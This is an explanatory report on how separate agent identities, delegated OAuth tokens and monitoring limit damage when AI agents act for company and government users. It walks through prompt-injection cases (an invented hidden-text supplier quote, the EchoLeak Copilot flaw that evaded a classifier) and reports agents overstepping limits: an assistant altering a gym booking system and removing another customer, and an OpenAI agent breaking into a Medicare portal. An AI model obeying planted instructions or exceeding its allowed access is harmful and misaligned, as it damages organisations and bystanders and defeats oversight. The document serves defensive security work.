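# Separate identities and context-aware monitoring for AI agents that act for users in companies and governments

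## What happens when an AI agent acts with a user's credentials?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little supervision. Companies and governments have started to give agents office work such as reading mail, querying databases and changing records. An agent doing this work needs access to the same systems as the employee it works for, and the quickest way to provide that access is to let it use the employee's account. The agent can then do whatever the employee can do, and so can anyone who gains control of the agent. Security engineers have two main ways to limit the damage. One is identity isolation, which gives the agent a separate entry in the organisation's directory, with its own credentials and only the rights its work requires. The other is context-aware monitoring, in which a separate component checks the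 agent's actions against the task, the user, the source of the data and the preceding steps, as well as against fixed permissions.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an AI agent works. The agent takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further context from other resources, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. One task may involve several rounds of fetching. Unlike older office automation, which follows steps a programmer fixed in advance, an agent chooses its next step based on what it has just read. This makes it useful for work that doesn't follow a set routine, but it also means that a document can change what the agent does.

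In an invented example, a procurement officer in a government agency has three quotes for laptops in her mailbox, each from a different supplier. She asks an agent to compare them and draft an order. The agent has to open the three emails, look up the suppliers in the agency's register and create a draft in the ordering system. Each of these steps is a tool call, a request by the agent to another program.

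Many agents make their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, to connect AI applications with external systems. Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools and data in a uniform format, so the agent's application can find and call them without custom code for each one. The July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main developer kits. A sample tool call in the announcement contains the method (`tools/call`), the name of the tool (`search`), the argument (a query for "otters"), and the name and version of the calling application. Any program could write that name and version, so proof of who is calling has to come from a credential.

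### Who is asking, and what they may do

A credential is a secret or key that proves who is making a request, such as a password, a private key or an API key (a long string that one program presents to another). Checking a credential is called authentication, which NIST's *Glossary* defines as the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of something, such as a password, that belongs to a particular account. Authorisation is the further decision to grant access. The procurement officer can authenticate and still have no right to open the agency's personnel files. Signing in opens a session, during which her browser sends a secret that ties each request to that sign-in, so she does not have to retype her password. Software that obtains this secret can act in her session until the session ends.

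NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) uses "subject" to mean a natural person. Many office sign-in systems are also designed on the assumption that the user is a person.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with giving a password to a third-party application, all of which apply equally to an AI agent. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gains far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit that access to some of her data or to a period of time. She can cut off one application only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposes the password and all the data it protects.

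OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token. This is a digital pass that an identity service issues with the owner's approval. A system accepts it for stated actions, usually for a limited time. In Hardt's example, a user lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without giving it her password. A token's scope lists the actions or resources it permits. The list is made up of short strings that the issuing service defines, and each additional string adds access. A token for the officer's agent might carry the scope `mail.read suppliers.read orders.draft` (the names are invented). Adding `suppliers.write` would let the holder change supplier records.

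Many tokens work for whoever presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two of the concept paper's authors, warns that long-lived tokens and API keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. API keys offer less control than tokens because they generally give access to a whole service, with no finer limits.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement gives the agent the officer's password or lets it run inside her open session. The receiving system, such as the supplier register, then gets her name with valid proof and logs the action as hers. This is called impersonation, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines as a state in which one party has all the rights of another within some defined context and is "indistinguishable" from the other there. NIST considers sharing credentials with agents already common. It describes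 a variant in which the agent runs on an employee's computer under her local account, where it can both pass for her and use everything she can reach. Impersonation undermines what auditors call non-repudiation, the assurance that people cannot plausibly deny actions recorded under their names, because an officer whose agent shares her account can always say that the agent did it.

A service account belongs to software instead of a person, and several programs often share one. The receiving system gets only the account's name and a static key. SC Media gives a typical log line, "agent-service-account called expenses-api". Nobody can tell from it whose expense report triggered the call or which function the agent used. The account also needs permissions for every job of every program that shares it, so its permissions tend to accumulate.

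If an agent has its own account, the security team can see which agent acted and can disable it without locking out the officer or halting other programs. However, the log doesn't show which user the agent acted for. This is harmless for a nightly job that serves no particular user, but it is a problem for an assistant that serves a dozen officers. The receiving system also checks only the agent's rights, so an officer without access to a contract file could obtain it by asking an agent that has access.

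In delegation, as Jones and colleagues define it, the agent keeps its own identity and represents a user who has passed some of her rights to it. Token formats vary, but the token typically carries information about both the agent and the user. The receiving system can check whether the user may take an action and whether this agent may take it for her. SC Media's sample log entry shows an agent "acting for" a named user and reading the balance of one specific account.

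The invented entries below show how the register's log might record the same change to supplier 4417's bank details.

| Arrangement | Identity the register receives | Log entry | What an investigator cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's password or session | The officer | "officer changed bank details, supplier 4417" | Whether she or the agent acted |
| Shared service account | The service account | "office-automation changed bank details, supplier 4417" | Which program acted, and for whom |
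| Agent's own account | The agent | "procurement-agent changed bank details, supplier 4417" | Which officer it was working for |
| Delegation | The agent and the officer | "procurement-agent, for officer, changed bank details, supplier 4417" | Whether the officer wanted this change |

A delegated record is only as reliable as the programs that pass it along. Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Security Best Practices* describes servers that take a token from the agent's application and forward it unchanged to the next service. That service's log may then show a different source and identity from the server that sent the request. MCP's authorisation rules forbid this practice.

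Whether an agent impersonates the user or has its own identity also doesn't determine how much it may do. An impersonating token can be limited to a single use, as Jones and colleagues note, and an organisation can give an agent its own account with administrator rights. A separate identity helps contain damage because the organisation can give it narrower rights. If the organisation doesn't do so, the separate identity mainly improves the log.

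### Injection, theft and overreach

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password or token. The agent itself makes the calls from its usual machine and with genuine credentials, so authentication succeeds at every step.

An attacker who steals a token or key from a configuration file can send requests from his own computer without using the agent. Safeguards inside the agent's software can't stop those requests, so the receiving system and the service that issues and revokes tokens must provide the defence. According to NIST, lost and misused long-lived tokens caused many serious security incidents long before agents existed. The term "compromised agent" covers both an agent that follows an attacker's instructions and one whose credentials an attacker holds.

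An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. NIST attributes this to broad instructions and probabilistic reasoning, which may lead an agent to try several routes to its goal, use unexpected tools or data, and delete a whole dataset or codebase in the process. In NIST's view, tight permissions do not fully prevent this, since an agent may exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential with more rights. NIST's post gives no figures on how often this happens. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions make a similar division, naming compromised identity, misconfiguration and actions beyond the delegated authority as separate causes of failure. Misconfiguration is perhaps better seen as an aggravating factor, because excess rights make an injection, a theft or an overreach worse.

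These problems need different remedies. A token that expires after a few minutes works well against theft but does little against injection, because a hijacked agent gets its next token as usual. Making the model more resistant to planted instructions does not help once a key has leaked. Narrowing the agent's rights reduces the harm from injection, theft and overreach, but does not prevent them.

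### The confused deputy

Programmers named the weakness behind injection, the "confused deputy", decades before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save statistics on its own use, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

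In Hardy's analysis, the code that wrote the output was correct until the compiler received the extra permission. The compiler then ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. In general, a confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate rights for a person who lacks them. Tymshare first added a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it, so a user who wants output in a certain file has to hand over the right to write there along with the name.

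A hijacked agent fits the definition of a confused deputy. The supplier cannot change the agency's records, but hidden text in its quote directs the agent, which has that access, to change them. The language model receives both the officer's request and the quote as text, with no dependable mark of which part carries her authority, much as the compiler could not keep its two authorities apart. At Tymshare, however, the compiler's own user misled it, whereas the officer is innocent and the instruction comes from a third party whose document she asked the agent to read. Her position also resembles the Trojan horse, which Hardy calls the companion problem, in which whoever starts a program yields their authority to it.

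Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security company, predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an attack on servers that relay requests to other services, in which a user's earlier consent lets an attacker's program skip the approval screen.

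### The officer's order

Suppose the procurement officer in the invented case has let the agent work inside her signed-in session with all her rights. She can read the agency's contract archive and send mail to any address. She can also edit the supplier register, because suppliers sometimes change banks. The third quote looks like an ordinary document, but below the price table it contains instructions, in white letters on a white page, to replace an existing supplier's bank details and send the current contract files to an outside address for verification.

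1. It opens the three emails and extracts their text, including the white letters.
2. It treats the hidden passage as part of the job and calls the supplier register to replace the bank account number. The register finds a valid session and an officer with the right to make the change, and saves it.
3. It searches the contract archive and opens the files, which the officer may read.
4. It sends the files from her mailbox to the outside address.
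5. It compares the three prices, drafts a correct order and reports that the work is done.

The officer reads a sensible comparison and approves the order. At the next payment run, the agency pays the established supplier's invoices into the attacker's account, and probably nobody notices until the supplier asks about the missing money. The contract files have already left the agency. Every log entry is under the officer's name and looks like her normal work. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance from six cyber agencies also describes this pattern.

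A request for confirmation might have stopped the change to the register. The Model Context Protocol specification tells applications to get the user's explicit consent before running any tool, but notes that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. According to NIST, people who get many such requests learn to click "allow" by reflex.

If the agency had used delegation but passed on all of the officer's rights, the register would have recorded the agent's name beside hers. This would have made the investigation easier, but the money would still have gone to the same account. Under the narrow scope `mail.read suppliers.read orders.draft`, the register would have refused the change, and the agent could not have opened the archive or sent the files. The hidden passage could still have included an instruction to recommend the attacker's quote over two better ones. Permissions would not have stopped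 the agent from following it, because the officer had asked the agent to recommend a quote.

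## How have agents and their credentials been compromised in practice?

The closest published counterpart to the procurement officer's case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single crafted email allowed someone with no account at the company to extract data through the assistant. The security firm Aim Labs discovered the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it before any known attack.

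### An email that could empty Copilot's context

When an employee asks Copilot a question, a search program fetches messages and files that look relevant, and the language model then reads them together with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and the text the model reads is its context. An email from a stranger could end up in the context next to confidential files. The researchers called the flaw "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything in it.

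Copilot was working for the signed-in employee, so the attacker needed no credential of his own. He could take any data in Copilot's context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft had already added a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and a filter that redacted links, which can carry data to an outside server in their addresses. Reddy and Gujral report that the attack got past both.

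Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch about four months later, in May. The flaw had also been open for an unknown time before the report. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had reached user data. Because researchers found the flaw by probing the product, the case doesn't show whether a customer's own monitoring would have detected an attack.

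A separate identity for Copilot would have changed little unless it also had narrower read access, which would have left less data in the context to steal. Removing its rights to send mail or edit records would not have been enough, because Microsoft's advisory describes a flaw that disclosed information over a network, and for that an attacker needs only data to read and a way to send it out. The narrow scope suggested for the procurement officer's agent included `mail.read`, so a similar flaw could still have exposed her mailbox. A check that stopped internal data from going to outside addresses would have addressed the leak directly, if it covered every route by which an answer can reach the network.

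### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers connected Drift to their other systems, particularly Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. These connections relied on OAuth tokens, which attackers stole without having to deceive the chat agent. According to a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025.

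*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, found that the thieves used the tokens in Salesforce from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. If they already held the tokens at the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later.

The thieves queried customer accounts, sales opportunities, user lists and support cases. They counted the records of each kind and exported large volumes. They then searched this data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Google's analysts judged that the thieves' main aim was to collect credentials. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

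Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thieves' first known use of them, but any working key in the stolen records stayed valid until its owner replaced it. In its first notice, on 26 August, Google repeated Salesloft's view that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google confirmed that the thieves also had tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as potentially compromised.

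Larsen and colleagues do not explain how the theft was first discovered. The thieves deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived and recorded Drift under its own identity. Google told customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user". The separate identity distinguished the thieves' queries from employees' work and let Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the integration without locking out any staff.

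However, the separate identity did not prevent the export, because the connection had permission to read everything the thieves took. If a customer had not given Drift access to its support cases, the thieves could not have used the connection to take them. Such a limit worked in Google Workspace, where the thieves could open only the individual accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

Monitoring might have shortened the theft. Google published 20 network addresses that the thieves had used, and 18 of them were exit points of Tor, a network that conceals where a request comes from. Salesloft's servers presumably had no reason to use Tor. A rule rejecting requests from Tor that used Drift's token would have blocked that traffic, though the thieves could have switched to other machines (they had already used two commercial cloud providers). Training the model to resist planted instructions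 would not have helped, because the theft did not involve the model.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage while working for its rightful user. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's digital intelligence agency, published a warning in August 2026 about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system so it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

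The Directorate calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. Its notice doesn't specify which account the assistant used, how long it had access or who noticed the change. If the assistant had had its own identity, the gym would have known that software made the change, but the removal would still have gone through. The booking system could have prevented the removal by checking whether the person behind the request was allowed to alter someone else's entry.

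The Directorate recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially where other users may be affected. Automatic monitoring would have been harder here than in the procurement case, because removing a rival from the waiting list served the user's task, while changing a supplier's bank details has nothing to do with comparing laptop prices. To catch the removal, a monitor would have needed a rule about other customers' entries as well as a description of the task.

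In this case the loss fell on a stranger, but an office agent usually has write access to its employer's records. NIST's example of overreach there is deleting a whole dataset or codebase. An agent without permission to delete could not do this by ordinary means, whichever identity it used. If it has that permission, the size of the loss depends largely on whether the organisation has a backup that the agent cannot reach.

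### The Medicare portal, where the agent had no identity

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that offers aggregate figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the site and is responsible for Medicare, had never given the agent an account.

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November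 2026. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare site, where it found a way, without an account or password, to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page.

OpenAI's description of what the agent obtained has changed. In an email to Services Australia on 10 September, its security team said the agent had obtained parts of internal program files and settings and a list of files, and had written a small test file to the server. The email mentioned no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's summary of that statement includes credentials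 among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI has said throughout that it found no evidence of access to individual patient records.

The intrusion itself was probably brief, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had set up continuing access. The flaw remained open for much longer:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally. It came up in a review of earlier runs, which the company began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.
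- On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later.
- On 15 September, Services Australia confirmed the flaw and took the site offline.

Services Australia did not detect the intrusion itself. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. The government later accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review but had not released the full report by November, according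 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Identity isolation could not protect Services Australia here because the agent never signed in, so there was no token to revoke or scope to narrow. The agency's own remedies were to repair the flaw or retire the site, which Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes as a legacy system. Closer monitoring of the server might have revealed the commands and the new file.

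OpenAI was the only party that could have controlled the agent itself, by checking its requests before they reached the internet. Kwon told the inquiry that the company has added monitoring so employees can halt a training run when a model uses the internet in a forbidden way, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This limits the harm only if staff react while the agent is still working. Software that automatically blocked forbidden requests would not depend on how fast staff react, but it would have to distinguish an attack on a public page from an ordinary query to it.

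OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian bodies. IT-Online relays the company's account of each:

| Body | How the agents got the data | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Victorian Agency for Health Information | With an exposed access key that they had discovered | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Through a public crime map, which supplies credentials for browser requests | Application configuration, operational jobs and logs, website metadata |
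| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Through outside browsing and download services and direct queries; attempts to bypass access controls failed | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public |

When the government first announced the breach, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said these contacts appeared normal and limited to public information. That description is hard to reconcile with the configuration data and operational logs in OpenAI's later account.

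The Victorian case most closely resembles the thefts that separate credentials are meant to contain. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of the data should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's policies. Replacing the exposed key would have stopped this use of it, and a key with narrower permissions would have exposed less data.

### How often planted instructions work

These incidents don't show how common such problems are, because nobody has published how many similar agents ran without trouble. OpenAI's review gives a rough idea of how common overreach is, but not hijacking. It covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and by early October 2026 the company had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Harmful runs seem to be rare, but many of them may have affected the same organisation, and the review was still under way. It cost more than half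 a million US dollars a day and used about 7,000 dedicated processors.

Testers can measure hijacking in a controlled experiment by giving an agent a routine job, planting an instruction in something it will read, and counting how often the agent carries out the instruction. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, ran such an experiment in early 2025. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of attempts, and the testers' new attacks raised the rate to 81%.

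Models have changed a great deal since then, so neither percentage describes the agents on sale in late 2026. Measuring rates for those agents requires tests with attacks written against them. Still, better attacks raised the rate from 11% to 81% on an agent that had looked fairly safe, so a low rate against familiar attacks in a newer test may mean only that nobody has tried hard enough yet. EchoLeak is a practical example, since its discoverers designed their email to get past a classifier that Microsoft was already using.

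An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has a 63% chance of at least one hijacking. Real attempts are not independent. A model that ignores a malicious text once will often ignore it again, which lowers the attacker's overall chance, while learning from each failure raises it. A success rate from a test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the testers made and whether they could adapt their attacks.

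## How can an agent have its own identity and still act for a user?

Some planted instructions will succeed and some credentials will leak, so an organisation also has to limit what a compromised agent can reach. With delegation, the receiving system can check both the user's rights and the agent's. The organisation must first register the agent, verify that the running program is that agent, and obtain the user's consent. Its identity service then exchanges the user's token for a delegated one, which the agent presents to a single system.

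### Registering the agent

Registering an agent creates an entry in the organisation's directory, which should record the agent's name, its purpose, the maximum permissions it can have and the person responsible for it. This owner approves changes, receives warnings and decides when to retire the agent. In the procurement case, the entry might be `procurement-agent`, owned by the head of purchasing, with permission to read mail and supplier records and to draft orders.

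The owner is usually a different person from the user. Security vendor CrowdStrike's post *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* gives the example of an HR manager who asks for a set of agents to handle staff cases. When the IT department sets up the agents, it decides what they may do, and the manager's relationship to them has no effect once they are running.

A single request can involve at least five identities, according to Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization*, a guide from another vendor. In the procurement case, the user is the officer, and the logical agent is `procurement-agent`, a name with a set of permissions. The workload is the process running on one of the agency's servers, the OAuth client is the software registered to request tokens, and the target is the supplier register. A simple application may combine several of these, but a larger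 one has to keep them separate because one server program may host several agents with different permissions, and twenty processes may run the same agent at once.

Arcjet also warns against accepting an identity from a prompt or from anything the model writes. Otherwise, the hidden text in the supplier's quote could tell the procurement agent to claim to be the payments agent.

### Proving which program is running

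If an agent proves its identity with a stored secret, anyone who copies the secret can impersonate it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open specification for identifying programs without a stored secret. Its best-known implementation, SPIRE, checks the machine and the program (a step called attestation) before it issues a credential.

1. A helper program on each server proves to a central SPIRE service which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
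2. When the agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password.
3. The helper asks the operating system about the process that made the request, such as which account it runs under and which software package it came from. It compares the answers with the registered entries.
4. If they match, the agent receives a signed credential that contains its name and expires soon. The helper renews it while the agent runs.

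A process on a developer's laptop that holds a copied user token would fail this check, but a hijacked agent would pass because reading a malicious quote doesn't change its software. An attacker with full control of the server could probably also pass by making their own process look like the registered one. Arcjet points out that the credential only identifies the program, and doesn't show that the user consented or give the program the right to use any business system.

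### Obtaining consent

In the usual OAuth procedure, the officer signs in to the identity service, sees which application is requesting which rights, and approves the request. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, argues that this procedure assumes that a person is present and that one application connects directly to one system. Agents often break both assumptions. CrowdStrike describes users who start a task and leave, agents started by automated workflows, and agents that call other agents.

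CIBA, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets an absent user approve an agent's request on another device, such as her phone. An administrator can also consent in advance for all employees. This avoids repeated prompts, but the record then shows only that the organisation allowed the agent to act for the officer, not that she knew about it.

Some agents have no user, such as one that processes a queue of invoices every night. Arcjet advises organisations to give such an agent its own limited rights and to record that it acted under the organisation's policy. A log that named the last person to deploy the agent as its user would be wrong.

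### Exchanging the token

OAuth Token Exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues that defines delegation and impersonation, also specifies how to request a delegated token. The agent's software sends the identity service the officer's token, a second token that identifies the agent, the name of the target system, and the scope the agent needs. The identity service validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this officer. To help the service decide, the officer's token can include a field called `may_act` that identifies the permitted agent.

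The agent's software should authenticate itself as well. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for others.

For the supplier register, the decoded contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "agency-identity-service",
  "sub": "officer-2071",
  "act": { "sub": "procurement-agent" },
  "aud": "supplier-register",
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
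  "iat": 1791795600,
  "exp": 1791795900
}
```

The format is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short block of structured text with a digital signature. The signature lets the register confirm that the service named in `iss` issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. The other fields have these meanings:

- `sub`, the subject, is the user whose rights the agent is using.
- `act`, the actor, is the agent that makes the request.
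- `aud`, the audience, is the system that may accept the token. The mail server would have to reject this one.
- `scope` lists the permitted actions, here only reading supplier records.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. It falls 300 seconds after `iat`, the time of issue, so the token works for five minutes.

Five minutes is not unusually short, and one example in the standard uses a token that lasts sixty seconds.

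The agent also needs access to the mail server and the ordering system, and it should get a separate token for each. Jones and colleagues explain that a token for several systems grants every listed scope at every listed system. Suppose all three systems used the plain scopes `read` and `write`, and the agent needed to read mail, read supplier records and write draft orders. A single token would grant six rights, including the rights to send mail and change supplier records. Three separate tokens would grant only the three rights the agent needs.

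### What the impersonation version loses

If the agent's software sends only the officer's token, the identity service has no actor to name and can issue only an impersonating token:

```json
{
  "iss": "agency-identity-service",
  "sub": "officer-2071",
  "aud": "supplier-register",
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "iat": 1791795600,
  "exp": 1791795900
}
```

This is still much safer than a password, because it works only at one system, for one kind of action, for five minutes. But without the `act` field, the register cannot apply a stricter rule to agents, such as refusing every change to bank details that an agent requests. It also cannot block the agent while still serving the officer.

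The loss may be only partial, because many tokens also contain a `client_id` field, which names the application that requested them. According to CrowdStrike, this field identifies the type of agent but not the particular task or session, and it would help an investigator only if the register recorded it.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the agent and its user. Many agents use no such token. The paper describes agents that operate websites through a browser or read data off the screen, so outside services cannot tell them from their users.

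### When one agent calls another

Suppose the procurement agent asks a supplier-check agent to find out whether the three bidders are in good standing. The supplier-check agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, and the new token's subject and actor fields record the path:

```json
{
  "sub": "officer-2071",
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-check-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "procurement-agent" }
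  }
}
```

The current actor, which is making the request, is the outermost, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest. The standard requires the register to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The earlier actors are listed for information.

The identity service therefore has to reduce the rights at each exchange. If the procurement agent may only read supplier records but the supplier-check agent may also change them, an exchange that doesn't reduce the rights could return a token with `suppliers.write`. The register would accept that token because it must ignore the procurement agent's narrower rights. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require every step to grant no more rights than the delegating party has. Arcjet says systems should also limit the length of the chain and reject loops.

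The nested record is also hard to verify across organisations. The last identity service signs the whole token, so a recipient has to trust that service's record of the earlier steps. *AI Identity* finds no widely deployed token format that lets a recipient verify the entire chain cryptographically. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six formats for such chains. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes using the `act` field consistently across token types. Both are individual drafts, not standards.

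### Calculating effective rights

A delegated request should succeed only if the user may take the action, the agent may take it, and the task needs it. If *U*, *A* and *T* are the sets of actions that meet each condition, the agent's effective rights are their intersection:

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

The invented figures below show how this rule applies to the officer and to a trainee who uses the same agent for the same comparison. The task needs three systems and twelve files (the three quotes and nine earlier laptop orders).

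| What the agent could reach | Officer: systems | Officer: files | Trainee: systems | Trainee: files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user may use | 14 | 20,000 | 4 | 500 |
| Everything the agent may use | 6 | 3,000 | 6 | 3,000 |
| What both may use | 5 | 2,400 | 3 | 150 |
| What both may use and the task needs | 3 | 12 | 3 | 8 |

With the officer's password, a hijacked agent could read 20,000 files. Under the full rule it could read twelve.

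If the archive checked only the agent's rights, the trainee could use the agent as a confused deputy to get any of 3,000 files, including 2,850 she isn't allowed to open herself. Under the rule, the agent can open only eight of the twelve files for her, so it has to report that four are missing or pass the job to someone with more access.

The identity service usually cannot enforce all of this alone. A scope such as `contracts.read` doesn't list individual files, so the archive has to look up the trainee in its own permission lists each time. If the archive checks only the scope, it gives her all 3,000 files.

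The rule can also be too strict. CrowdStrike describes an HR agent that has general access to salary data but should see only the salary of the employee whose case it is handling. If that employee has no right to query the payroll database herself, a literal intersection would be empty and the agent could not help her. The organisation then has to define *U* more broadly, as the records it allows her to consult through the agent.

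### Deciding what the task needs

The user's and the agent's rights are already recorded in directories and permission lists, but somebody has to work out *T* for each new task. If the agent chooses its own scopes after reading the quotes, the hidden text can influence the choice. It's safer to set the rights before it reads the quotes, using only the officer's request. But then an agent that later needs another system has to stop and ask.

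In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) suggest that the user describe the agent's limits in ordinary language, for example that it may read and write the folders for one project but not the financial folders. A language model translates the description into formal rules, the user corrects and approves them, and conventional software enforces them.

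South and colleagues distinguish rules about tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from rules about resources, such as which folders an agent may open. They recommend relying mainly on resource rules, because resources are easy to list and rules about them are unambiguous. They consider natural language too unreliable to be the only control, since the meaning of a phrase like "sensitive data" can change with context. Resource rules also hold even if someone tricks the model. However, they leave to future work the question of how accurately natural-language instructions can be translated into resource rules. A user who approves a long list of rules without reading it would not catch a mistake.

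Their proposal also includes a different kind of delegated token. The user registers the agent with the service that handles her sign-in. Three linked tokens then accompany the agent's requests:

- an ordinary sign-in token that identifies the user
- an agent token that identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits
- a delegation token that refers to the other two, states the permitted scope and expiry, and carries the user's own digital signature

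In Token Exchange, the identity service certifies the delegation. Here the user signs it herself, which gives an outside service better evidence that she knowingly granted these rights. But every user then needs a signing key, which an ordinary password sign-in doesn't provide. If the key were stored on her computer where a local agent could use it, a hijacked agent could perhaps sign its own delegation.

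The description of the agent's limits is useful for more than security. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine site with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent cannot process video, so it ignores a specialist's recorded assessment and bases its diagnosis on the text alone. If the site had received a description of this limit, it could have asked a person to review the recording.

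### Standards that tighten a token

Scopes are often too coarse to express what a task needs. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) replace the short strings with structured descriptions. For the officer's order, the description might be:

```json
{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "actions": ["draft"],
  "suppliers": ["5102", "5207", "5311"],
  "max_total_eur": 25000
}
```

A token with these details would let the agent draft an order of up to €25,000 from one of the three bidders. The ordering system has to interpret and enforce each field, which takes its developers more work than supporting a plain scope.

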